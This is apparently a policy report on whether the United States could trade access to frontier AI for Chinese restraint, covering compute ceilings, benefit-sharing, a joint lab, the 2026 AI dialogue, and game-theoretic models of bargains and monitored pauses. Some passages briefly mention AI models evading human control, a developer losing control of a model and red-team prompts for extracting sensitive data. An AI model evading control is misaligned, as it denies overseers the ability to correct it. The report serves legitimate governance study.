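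The sharer would want to keep lowering the limit, while the recipient would probably demand that it go up because the sharer's data centres would be growing. A limit that once allowed the recipient a tenth of the sharer's computing power might soon allow it only a hundredth. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, a Foreign Ministry spokesman already accuses Washington of using such controls to suppress the development of China's high-tech industries.

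Under a permanent ceiling on computing power, China would have to accept second place in a technology that both governments consider decisive. It would have to restrain its own chip makers just as they were improving, and then rely on access to the shared model that the United States could withdraw. Civilian companies would lose computing power too, even those with no connection to the model. If China expects to catch up within ten years anyway, it would be giving up a lot for something it might soon build itself.

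A ceiling that expired after a few years would be easier to accept, as the five-year freeze on missile launchers was in 1972. The two governments could also set it as a percentage of American computing power, so that it rose as the American total did. But China could not take that total on trust, so the United States would have to let Chinese inspectors count its chips as well.

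## Proposals to trade access to frontier AI

Few published proposals would require China to accept a permanent limit on its computing power in exchange for American AI. Most are designed to keep the sharing country's relative loss small enough that the recipient needs to give little or nothing in return. They involve withholding the most powerful technology, giving both countries the same model, or sharing only what makes AI safer. Another proposal is to loosen chip controls in exchange for China keeping its best models out of public circulation.

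| Design | What the sharer gives | What it wants in return | What limits the recipient's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit-sharing | Money, services or monitored access to weaker models | Restraint, or support for common safety rules | The sharer chooses the model and can slow or stop the service |
| Joint laboratory | An equal share in the world's best model | The same from its rival | Nothing, but neither country pulls ahead |
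| Chips for non-proliferation | Looser export controls | Government review of new models and an end to publishing their weights | Whatever controls remain |
| Safety methods only | Ways to test and control models | Similar methods, and fewer accidents abroad | The sharer withholds methods that would make models much more capable |

The sharer can do without a side payment if the recipient's gain is small enough compared with its own. In the worked example, a is the sharer's gain, b is the recipient's and k is the weight on the gap. The sharer's score without a payment is (1 + k)a − kb, which is at least zero when

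b / a ≤ (1 + k) / k

With k at 0.5, the sharer will accept a deal only if the recipient gains at most three times as much as the sharer. It refused in the original example because the recipient gained five times as much. With k at 5, the limit falls to 1.2 times, so a sharer that cares mainly about its lead will give away very little for free.

### Sharing benefits but not power

Supporters of strategic benefit-sharing want the United States to use some of its gains from AI to reach agreements with other governments. Benefit-sharing gives the recipient money, medicines or a useful service and leaves the balance of power roughly where it was. Supporters distinguish it from power-sharing, which shifts that balance, for example by handing over frontier model weights, offensive military technology or a veto over how the sharer uses its own models. The two can overlap, because a large enough grant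 that the sharer cannot take back would also make the recipient more powerful.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a survey for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three things a country could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or part of the money those systems earn. Resources are probably the most dangerous to share with a rival, since it could use them to build its own models. Money looks safer as long as export controls limit the AI hardware the rival can buy, though the rival could still spend the money on weapons.

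Monitored access gives the sharer the most ways to limit what it shares. The sharer could offer a model one to three generations behind its best, or a narrow one that only helps design drugs or manage supply chains. It could also refuse requests, slow the service, limit the number of copies running at once, or cut the recipient off.

Offering an older model works well for a country with no frontier developers, but much less well for China. The financial journalist Sebastian Mallaby told The Wire China in May 2026 that Chinese developers were about six months behind American ones. If so, a year-old American model would offer them almost nothing new, while a three-month-old one would give away half the lead. Access could still have value because it includes use of the sharer's chips, which Chinese companies are short of, but then the sharer is in effect providing computing power.

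One suggestion is to give a rival narrow models that help mainly with defence, in return for a promise to stop certain dangerous work and not to steal model weights. A model that detects new diseases might qualify. A model that finds software flaws would be riskier, because the recipient could use it to repair its own systems or to break into someone else's.

Dennis and colleagues list five difficulties with sharing AI's benefits, mostly with poorer countries in mind. Markets may spread the benefits anyway, the parties' interests may conflict, sharing may increase risks, leading states may put their own strategy first, and a powerful state may use the benefits for coercion. Coercion is an especially awkward problem between rivals, because the sharer wants to be able to cut off the service if the recipient breaks its promises, but the recipient will see that ability as a threat.

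This becomes a serious obstacle if the United States wants a large concession, such as an end to China's own frontier programme. To make its offer believable, the United States might have to share power in a way it could not reverse, which benefit-sharing is meant to avoid.

The two governments could move in small, reversible steps, with China pausing its programme before dismantling anything. But a pause becomes harder to reverse the longer it lasts. If American developers kept working, a Chinese programme that restarted after two years would be about two years further behind.

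The two governments could also use escrow, in which a third party holds a deposit and hands it over if the depositor breaks the agreement. In the worked example, a recipient that took the weights and stopped paying raised its score from 6 to 14. A deposit would have to be worth at least 4 to remove that incentive, which is as much as the recipient owed. The recipient would in effect be paying the whole price up front, to a third party that both governments would have to trust.

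None of these arrangements would work if one country gained so large an advantage that it could break its promises without consequence. Supporters of benefit-sharing acknowledge this problem but offer no clear solution. Very advanced AI might give its owner new weapons or protection from nuclear retaliation, and the threat of sanctions or a forfeited deposit would then do little to deter it. A rival that expected this might refuse to give up its own programme on any terms. If a bargain is possible, it probably has to be made while each side can still punish the other for breaking it.

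A government that expects Washington to pay countries for slowing down also has a reason to speed up first, so that it has more to sell. The H20 dispute raised a similar worry about export controls.

### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal uses shared benefits to hold a coalition together. Its members, probably led by the United States, would regulate AI at home and keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. In return, they would share in AI's benefits to offset the costs of regulation. The state with the technology would thus pay others to accept restraint, the reverse of the payment in the worked example.

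The name recalls Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that spread civilian nuclear technology. That precedent is somewhat worrying, because Fuhrmann found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes.

The coalition has most to offer countries that cannot build frontier models. China already has capable models and a growing chip industry, so it would give up more by joining and need the benefits less. It might also object to rules written by its rival. Chips for Peace could still make a later bargain with China easier, since China would find it harder to get the same technology from a coalition member without conditions.

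### One laboratory for two rivals

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the U.S. and Chinese governments build the world's best AI laboratory together. It would merge a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, which would become "OpenSeek". Both governments would put their AI investment into the lab, which would train one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions. The countries would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally.

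Some proponents of trading access to frontier AI reject disarmament because a frontier model has many uses besides war. A country that gives up missiles can spend the money on hospitals, but giving up frontier AI would also mean losing the medical research it might have produced. They also point out that a model can be copied at almost no cost, so the leader could let its rival catch up immediately. But the leader would lose its lead as soon as both countries had the same model.

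Whether the leader should accept that loss depends on how it rates its chances in a race. Suppose winning is worth 10 to either country, losing is worth −20, and a joint laboratory is worth zero. If each has an even chance of winning, each can expect −5 from racing, and both should join the laboratory. If the leader has an 80 per cent chance, it can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 from the race, while its rival can expect −14. The leader would then join only if paid at least 4, and the rival would pay up to 14.

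Reciprocity can replace a side payment only if the two countries are fairly evenly matched and agree that they are. If both governments believed they had an 80 per cent chance of winning, neither would join, although they could not both be right.

A country that promised to share its AI could give its rival an inferior model and secretly keep a better one. Goldstein and Salib would address this by making the joint laboratory so good that a secret project could not beat it. The laboratory would offer the highest pay, recruit the best researchers from both countries and quickly build up the world's largest stock of computing power. The kind of conversations that leak secrets between competing companies would help both governments keep up.

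This would make it harder to start a separate frontier programme from nothing, but a cheating government would already have the joint model and know how the laboratory had trained it. It could secretly improve that model with far less computing power than the original training had taken. It would have a legitimate reason for some of this work, since each country is supposed to have its own version. The chips set aside for running the models would also help, because developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt problems and rewarding its successes, which uses many of the same chips.

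The merger would also leave out other American and Chinese companies that employ skilled researchers and own large data centres. The two governments would have to close those companies' frontier programmes, bring them into the laboratory or inspect them, and inspection would raise the verification problems that the laboratory was supposed to reduce. The planners of 1946 similarly hoped that their Authority would make verification easier by doing its own weapons research, but they also wanted it to control the uranium.

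Dividing the computing power would be another large concession by the United States. If it had five chips for every Chinese one, an equal split would leave each country with three, so the United States would give up two of its five. Goldstein and Salib have a good reason to ask for this, since a model is of little use to a country that can barely run it. But Congress seems very unlikely to approve the transfer while it is trying to tighten export controls.

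One advantage of the joint laboratory over paying for weights in instalments is that both countries receive each new model at the same time, so neither has to deliver first and wait for the other, as in the Berlin settlement. If the partnership broke down, both would still have the latest model. China could accept that, but the United States could not recover the lead it had when it joined.

### Looser chip controls for closed models

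Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the American chip controls in January 2023, but by 2026 he was arguing in the *New York Times* that they had failed and that the United States should seek an AI safety agreement with China. He had just spent eight days there on a book tour and, by his estimate, had about 30 conversations about AI. People kept bringing up safety without being asked. He does not claim that this was a proper survey, and his Chinese translator warned him that few in the Communist Party wanted anything but faster progress.

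Mallaby's main concern is open-weight models, which anyone can download. Chinese companies have released many of their best models this way. He expects that criminals or terrorists would soon misuse an open-weight model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos. Under his proposed agreement, each government would review new models before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and neither would let companies publish the weights of powerful ones. He thinks other countries would have to accept this because none of them has the chips, equipment and software to develop frontier AI independently.

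Mallaby would not lift the chip controls unilaterally, but he told The Wire China that removing or loosening them could be a "sweetener" if China needed one. The American government would give up some of its lead in return for protection against third parties, and China would benefit from that protection too.

How much the United States would lose from this depends on how well the controls work. Chris McGuire, who worked on them in the Biden White House, debated Mallaby in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* (2026) and argued that they become more damaging as frontier models need more chips. As Mallaby says, a lead of three to six months may matter less than how quickly each country puts AI to use. But McGuire hopes the controls will stretch the lead to 18 or 24 months, which China could not easily make up elsewhere.

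To apply the worked example to this disagreement, suppose that keeping powerful models out of criminals' hands is worth 4 to each country. If looser controls are worth only another 2 to China, as Mallaby's argument suggests, the United States gains 4 and China gains 6, so the United States should accept if k is 2 or lower. If McGuire is right and the chips are worth another 10, China gains 14, and the United States should accept only if k is 0.4 or lower.

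McGuire also said that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, China would not feel the full effect for a few years. Washington could much more quickly cut off Chinese companies that trained their models on American cloud services, at least if it knew which customers were Chinese. A sharer that wanted to follow Mallaby's plan cautiously could therefore offer rented computing power in American data centres before selling any more chips.

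China might not want H200s as a side payment, given how few it had let in. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) reports that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the two sides had not discussed chip controls in Beijing in May. Trivium concluded that easing the controls no longer seemed to be a top priority for China. China might still accept newer chips or the machines for making them. The machines would probably be the most attractive offer, but they would also help China do without American chips permanently.

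Congress might not let a president offer a rival state access to frontier AI. According to Chatham House, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several export-control bills in April 2026. In the 1970s, Congress changed the terms of a trade agreement with the Soviet Union after the president had negotiated it.

Analysts who favour talks with China have also rejected this kind of exchange. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, says the United States was right to refuse "chips for safety" in 2024 and should refuse it again. At talks in Geneva that year, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy officials who wanted export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want to exclude export controls, open-source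 policy and access to American models from US-China talks.

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) gives the most persuasive objection to trading AI access for safety commitments. Making AI safe takes sustained effort on a changing problem, and a government that does it only as a concession to a rival will do it badly. This objection is strong against buying a general promise of "more safety" but weaker against buying a ban on open weights, because anyone can see whether a company has published a model. The United States could check that part of Mallaby's agreement without inspectors, though it would learn much less about how carefully Chinese officials reviewed models before release.

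Jack Goldsmith of Harvard Law School made a different objection to Mallaby. A nuclear weapon is easy to distinguish from a power station, but the same AI model can do both harmless and dangerous work, so it would be hard to define what a treaty prohibited. The two governments would have to decide which models were too powerful to publish, and revise that decision as older capabilities became common.

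China may restrict its best models for its own reasons. Mallaby reports that one Chinese chief executive was unsure how much longer his company could keep publishing weights, and he takes this as evidence of a shared interest. It is also a reason for the United States to offer little in return, since it could end up making concessions for something China was about to do anyway. Mallaby replies that without an agreement, China might restrict a dangerous model at home and still let companies release it abroad.

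### Sharing only safety methods

A state can avoid most of these problems if it shares only what makes AI safer. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These devices prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States asked for nothing in return because it was safer if Soviet weapons had good locks, and the early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how American weapons worked.

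Few AI safety methods are so easy to separate from the rest of the technology. Training models on human ratings of their answers, for instance, made them better behaved but also much more useful. Bucknall and colleagues therefore suggest checking any proposed cooperation for four risks:

- It could advance the most capable AI systems everywhere.
- It could help the rival more than the country sharing the method.
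- It could expose sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a country's computer networks.
- It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in software that both countries use.

They judge research on verification and common protocols to be easier than the other areas. Verification research is easier because checking a claim about a model or data centre need not make anyone's AI more capable. It can still expose details of hardware and security, and a dishonest partner could plant a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. They suggest doing the work in the open and paying outsiders to find such flaws. Common protocols, such as standards for reporting accidents or protecting model weights, mostly record what both sides already know.

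Shared infrastructure is riskier because chips and software built for safety research can serve other purposes. Joint testing is also difficult, because testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon requires knowing a good deal about making one. Bucknall and colleagues do not rule out cooperation in either area.

Sheehan offers a simpler criterion. He thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that would make a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable. He includes tests for whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade human control among such techniques, though he accepts that discussing them is delicate.

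The rule for sharing without a payment can be applied to his numbers on the generous assumption that safety and capability have a common unit. Suppose a safer Chinese model is worth 25 to each country, since an accident could harm both, and the extra capability is worth 2 to China alone. The ratio of China's gain to the American gain is then 27 to 25, and the United States should share the technique unless k, the weight on the gap, is above 12.5, which is very high. No such unit exists, however, and officials in the two countries could easily disagree about which side of the line a technique falls on.

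The calculation also assumes that China would use the technique only to reduce accidents. A Chinese company that had withheld a powerful model because it could not control it might release the model once it had a better method of control. The technique would then add far more than 2 per cent to China's capabilities, even if it left the model's test scores unchanged. The sharer would need to ask which models the recipient was withholding, and the recipient would probably refuse to say.

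Singer suggests that the two countries could discuss how to organise "red teams", which try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the problem. He says they should not reveal specialist knowledge in fields such as biology, or the prompts they use to extract sensitive data. He wants AI companies to help decide what is safe to share, and officials to keep the companies' commercial interests in mind.

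The exchange could go both ways. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark found the lab's results similar to his company's. Sheehan thinks the United States could learn from China's experience of registering and testing models, though he would not copy its controls on speech.

Safety methods give the recipient little of what it wants most, so a state that shares them needs little compensation and cannot get much in return. China would not limit its computing power or stop developing frontier models in exchange for advice on testing. Sheehan accepts this and treats binding agreements as a bonus. He expects each government to act on safety out of self-interest, and hopes that regular contact will at least stop each from assuming that the other is taking no precautions.

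### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The two governments have chosen something close to Sheehan's approach. After the Beijing summit in May, they agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI, and they held the first session in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's Commerce Ministry as saying that the session took place during trade talks in the United States, just before Xi's visit.

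At the end of the visit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the next meeting was due by November. The White House said both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), called it artificial intelligence.

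The incident channel seems to pass all four of Bucknall and colleagues' checks, because a country can give a warning without explaining how its models work. But Berkowitz notes that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each government would tell the other. A company that loses control of a model may not know for days whether it has a serious problem, and its government will be reluctant to tell a rival about an embarrassing failure. Bucknall and colleagues had already suggested that countries define an AI incident jointly, and agreeing on that definition would be a sensible first task for the dialogue.

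On 10 November, before the leaders met in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether that exchange has begun, or whether the round planned for November took place separately from the leaders' meeting on 19 November.

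After the Shenzhen talks, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Rediff (2026) also gives the Chinese account, in which Xi spoke more generally about preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted reasonable rules for AI, according to Reuters' *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*.

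The military understanding covers many more decisions than the one Xi reached with President Joe Biden in November 2024, but it is much vaguer. The earlier statement, which China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* describes as brief and non-binding, said that a human, not AI, should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*, neither government had explained how the new understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. An officer who approves hundreds of targets an hour on a computer's advice is at least formally involved in the decision, but outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether he had exercised any judgment.

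As reported, none of these agreements offers China access to an American model, its weights or more computing power. The United States tightened its rules on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that it would continue to restrict sales of advanced chips. Washington therefore had no relative loss for China to offset, and China made no binding promise in return.

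The arrangement could still become a venue for bargaining, because the first dialogue took place within the trade talks and Bessent has spoken for the American side on both trade and AI. Officials already discussing tariffs and soybeans could easily add chips or access to models. Anyone hoping for a package deal would welcome that, but Sheehan wanted to avoid it.

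## Two models of a bargain between an AI leader and a follower

No government has yet traded frontier AI for a rival's restraint, so whether such a trade could last is partly a theoretical question. Two papers treat it as a game between a state that leads in AI and a state that follows. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader shares knowledge with the follower in exchange for the follower staying out of the race. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause by both states and works out how long they would be willing to pay to check on each other.

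Both papers should be read with some caution. Stafford and Trager's is a preliminary draft from July 2022, though GovAI's *International institutions and agreements* lists it as a journal article without naming a journal. Gan's is a single-author preprint from November 2026. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, and takes responsibility for the result.

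### Paying the follower in knowledge

In Stafford and Trager's model, each state starts with a stock of AI knowledge, counted in discoveries, and the leader has more. In every round, each state decides whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research has a fixed chance of producing one discovery and a fixed chance of causing a failure, such as an accident, that harms both states. At the end of the round, the state that is ahead can share any amount of its extra knowledge. Sharing carries no risk of failure for the follower, because the leader has already tested what it shares.

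Any new discovery at the frontier may turn out to be transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. Neither state knows in advance which discovery it will be. Once one state reaches it, that state gains and the other loses in every later round, and neither has any further moves.

An ordinary discovery is also worth an amount α to the leader in each round while only the leader has it, and α/2 to each state once both have it. When the leader hands over a discovery, it therefore loses exactly what the follower gains. The joint gain in this bargain comes from the follower saving the cost of research and causing no failures.

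Under the bargain, the follower does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares one older one, so the follower stays the same number of steps behind. When the leader reaches transformative AI, it keeps it to itself. If the follower does any research, or the leader makes a discovery and shares nothing, both states race from then on.

The follower gives up its chance of winning and knows it will bear the loss of coming second. It may still accept the bargain, because it would probably have lost the race anyway and now gets a steady supply of tested technology for free. The technology is a side payment from the sharer to the recipient, whereas in the worked example at the start of this report the recipient had to pay the sharer.

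### Why money can fail where knowledge succeeds

The leader could offer money instead. A single large payment has a commitment problem, because the follower can take the money and go back to its research. Regular payments look safer, since the leader can stop them if the follower cheats, but then the follower has to worry that the leader will stop paying even if it complies.

Suppose the follower is two discoveries behind and would give up the race for good if it fell five behind. While the leader pays and the follower waits, the gap grows. Once it reaches five, the leader would stop paying because the follower is no longer a threat. The follower foresees this, so it would start racing again at a gap of four, while it still has a chance. The leader foresees that too, so at three it would not pay for restraint that is about to end. The same reasoning applies at two, where they start, so the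 two states never make the deal.

Sharing knowledge avoids this because the gap stays at two. The follower's threat to resume is as strong after fifty rounds as after one, and the leader keeps sharing because a race would still be dangerous.

The argument against money holds only in some cases. When Stafford and Trager added monetary payments to the model, they found cases in which money and knowledge both worked, and others in which only money did. Knowledge had the advantage when discoveries came quickly but transformative AI was probably a long way off. When discoveries come slowly, a follower may collect payments for long enough to make waiting worthwhile, even if it expects them to stop one day.

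They also mention that, besides cash, the leader could offer monitored access, which lets the follower use the leader's technology without learning how it works. In the model, this has the same weakness as money. The follower benefits from the service but learns little, so it falls further behind until the leader can safely switch the service off. Monitored access protects the leader better than handing over weights does, but for the same reason it leaves the follower with less to fall back on if the leader breaks its promise.

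The arrangement depends on the follower being able to restart its research. In the model, a state that has done no research for years resumes with the same chance of a discovery as the leader. A real state would have lost some of its researchers to other work and would need many chips. Old research results give a country little leverage if it cannot train a large model. A limit on the follower's compute, which the sharer might otherwise want as compensation, would therefore weaken the follower's ability to hold the sharer to the deal.

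### How far behind the follower has to be

Stafford and Trager find that when ordinary discoveries are worth little, a bargain gets easier as the leader pulls ahead. A follower far enough behind then accepts the deal, or drops out without one. When ordinary discoveries are worth more, the follower would do research however far behind it was, and a deal may be possible only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. If these discoveries are worth too much, no deal is possible, whatever the size of the gap.

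In one example, research has a 40 per cent chance of producing a discovery in each round, and one discovery in ten turns out to be transformative AI. The two states can make a deal only if the follower is exactly two discoveries behind. If the follower is one behind, it would rather race because its chance of winning is good enough. If it is three or more behind, the leader would rather keep its discoveries to itself.

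A rough calculation from their figures shows why the leader stops sharing. If it withholds a discovery, it gains 0.45 in each later round, or about 8.6 in total after discounting each later round by 5 per cent. In the resulting race, the follower's failures would reduce the leader's payoff by only about 2.7. The leader will therefore keep its word only if it fears losing as well as accidents.

For the same reason, higher stakes can make agreement easier. In that example, a state that comes second loses 4 in every later round. If the loss is only 1, the follower is willing to cooperate at any gap, but the leader never is, because it has too little to lose by coming second.

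Stafford and Trager see a similar pattern in the history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. From 1967, the superpowers added promises of civilian technology to the treaty after countries objected, including several that were close to being able to build a bomb. For AI, it is hard to say whether a lead of about six months is one step, two or ten. Stafford and Trager leave open how to measure a unit of research, but suggest that the leader could hand over everything it had discovered up to a certain date, or release particular results on a schedule.

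If their result holds, effective export controls could make this kind of bargain impossible. With the longer lead that Chris McGuire hopes for, the United States might not think Chinese restraint was worth paying for, while China continued its own research and had accidents as a result.

### When one state cannot check on the other

In the basic model, each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager relax this in two ways, one at a time.

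First, they assume the follower can do research in secret. It can make little use of its secret discoveries without revealing them, and a failure would also reveal them. But if it is lucky, it reaches transformative AI first, and otherwise it keeps receiving the leader's old discoveries. For some parameter values, the follower gains by cheating, so the leader refuses the deal. For others, the follower does better by staying honest even though the leader cannot check, especially if transformative AI is probably many rounds away or failures are likely or damaging.

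If the follower cannot see the leader's discoveries, it can no longer demand something each time the leader makes one, so the two agree on a timetable, with one discovery due every so many rounds. An unlucky leader may run out of discoveries to share, and the deal then collapses because the follower cannot tell bad luck from cheating. The timetable can still work if ordinary discoveries are neither too rare nor too common, their value is moderate, and each has only a small chance of being transformative AI.

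Neither variation covers the case in which both states are uninformed, which is probably closer to the position of Washington and Beijing. The model also fixes the chance of failure, so a state cannot choose to go more slowly and carefully. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let states trade safety against performance, and find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. If so, the benefit of avoiding a race could be larger than a model with a fixed chance of failure implies.

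### Why a pause leaves less and less time to respond

Gan starts from a different agreement, in which both states stop improving their most capable models but continue safety research. The agreement is inspired by a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to pause together for five years from 2035. Neither state pays the other. Each benefits because the other has also stopped, and the danger is that one secretly keeps improving its models.

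The follower in this model advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it picks up ideas that spread from the leader. If a is the speed of its own research, G is the gap in capability and δ is the fraction of the gap that spreading ideas close each month, its total speed is a + δG. Suppose the leader now stops. The gap shrinks, so there is less left to learn from the leader, and the follower slows down. With a held constant, it catches up after

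T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months. A follower that was keeping pace six months behind would need about 12 months to draw level if it had been getting about 80 per cent of its progress from the leader's ideas. A leader that pauses alone therefore has more time than the size of its lead suggests.

But chips keep accumulating during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, and that four times as much computing power makes research twice as fast. Neither state uses the extra chips to improve its models while both comply, but if the follower starts cheating after two years, its own research begins at four times the speed it would have had on the first day. It cannot take ideas from the leader any faster, so the time it needs falls by about half instead of three-quarters.

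| Month in which secret work begins | Months the follower needs to catch up | Value of cooperating, after the cost of monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

The gap in capability is the same in every row, so anyone comparing the two countries' best models would conclude that the leader was as safe as ever. An inspection system that took ten months to catch a violation would be fast enough at the start, but after a year the follower could overtake the leader before the inspectors noticed.

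### How much monitoring the two states will pay for

The last column of the table comes from a game in which the leader proposes a level of monitoring and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, they race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then decides whether to comply or cheat. If inspectors catch one state cheating in time, the other can start developing again, which leads to a race.

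Gan assigns each state a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, 1.0 in a race, and 0.6 if it keeps waiting while its rival advances. If q is the chance of being caught in time, a state that cheats can expect 3.2(1 − q) + 1.0q. Complying is at least as good as cheating once q reaches about 32 per cent, so monitoring has to catch cheating in time at least that often.

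Each state gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, and will not spend more than that on monitoring. At the cost Gan assumes, spending 1.5 pays for inspections that would take 18 months on average to discover a violation. These inspections need about 6.9 months to have a 32 per cent chance of discovering one. The agreement is therefore possible only while the follower would need at least that long to catch up, which is the case until 18.9 months into the pause. Adequate monitoring is still possible after that, but it costs more than either state gains by cooperating.

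| Terms | Catch-up time the agreement needs (months) | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Leader takes one month to restart | 7.89 | 14.8 |
| Leader takes two months to restart | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Both do the same safety research, with verification | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |

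The follower normally learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If the agreement requires it to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify this, the simulated risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause falls by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the risk in the game, which raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and each state will pay more for monitoring, so the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

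Halving the cost of monitoring, with no change in safety research, extends it to month 31.8. Changing both would not extend it further, because the length of the pause sets the limit at that point. In month 31.8 of a 36-month pause, the leader is due to restart in 4.2 months, which is as long as the follower would need to catch up.

### How far to trust the dates

The dates come from numbers that Gan describes as illustrative. Some are judgments by the AI Futures Project, which estimated that the follower was six months behind and would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. It expected that AI developed at full speed would take 18 months to go from automating a programmer's work to surpassing human experts in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. Gan assumed the values of winning, surviving and monitoring. The general conclusion, that growing computing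 power shortens the time to respond, depends much less on these numbers than the dates do.

The game also assumes lower risks than the simulation it is based on. In the simulation, a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join a race, so its threat to restart would not deter the rival. A race becomes survivable enough for the threat to work only after 6.1 months of safety research, and monitoring becomes too expensive by month 10.4. With the simulation's numbers, the agreement would be possible for only about four months.

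Another assumption is that the follower wins something important by drawing level with the frozen leader. In the simulation, the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts even if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited out the whole 36 months. Deterring the follower's secret work is therefore worthwhile only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower could use it for a military or cyber attack before the leader recovered.

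The follower in the basic example is also weak. Its own research matches what the leader could do with 1.7 per cent of its computing power, and it gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. China looks much stronger, since its companies train capable models of their own. A follower that was six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement could not begin unless monitoring became cheaper.

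This kind of deterrence also gives a sharer little safety. Monitoring that is just good enough to make cheating unprofitable still lets 68 per cent of attempts succeed. At the start of the pause, reducing that to 10 per cent would cost each state about 5.2, more than three times what it gains by cooperating. A government might accept the weaker standard if it trusted its rival to calculate correctly, but not if it expected the rival to gamble.

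### Agreeing in advance on how to stop

If an agreement becomes harder to keep over time, the two states need to know when and how it ends. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines eight sets of international commitments, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate. None of them specifies the conditions under which its restrictions would no longer be necessary, and they mostly describe how a member can leave.

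Finke compared seven ways to decide when to relax a limit on the computing power that developers use to train AI. The comparison was based mainly on how accurately each would reflect the danger, and then on how much freedom it left governments, how easily they could check it and whether earlier treaties had used it successfully. Only progress in making AI safe scored high on accuracy, but it has little precedent and experts disagree about what would count as progress. A fixed date is easy to check and has often worked, but the danger may not have passed by then. Developers who expected the limit to lapse could also use the time to prepare to speed up, which is another form of the problem in Gan's model.

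Finke recommends a five-year agreement that creates a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the members have not accepted any conditions after five years, they can extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events required it. The notice period is based on the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre so far. If a country outside the agreement suddenly bought enough chips to compete, members would have about four months to prepare.

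Five years is much longer than any of the times in Gan's main example. The two agreements differ, since a limit on training computation lets developers keep improving their models by other means, while Gan's states stop altogether. Still, if the time to respond shrinks at anything like the rate in the table, the members should review their inspections every few months instead of waiting for the organisation's report.

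The notice period could also cause trouble if it applied to a state responding to a violation. In Gan's basic example, a four-month delay before restarting would require the follower to be at least 10.9 months from catching up, and the agreement would last less than four months. The treaty would need to let a member respond to a proven breach at once, and apply the notice period only to members leaving for other reasons.

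### What happens to the sharer's lead

Under Stafford and Trager's bargain, the leader stays exactly as many discoveries ahead as when it began and is certain to reach transformative AI first. It gives up the wider lead it would have if the follower simply stopped, and half of what each shared discovery would have earned it. In return, the follower restrains its own development. Even a leader that is sure of winning can benefit from that restraint, because the follower causes no accidents, but it will keep sharing only if those accidents would have been harmful enough.

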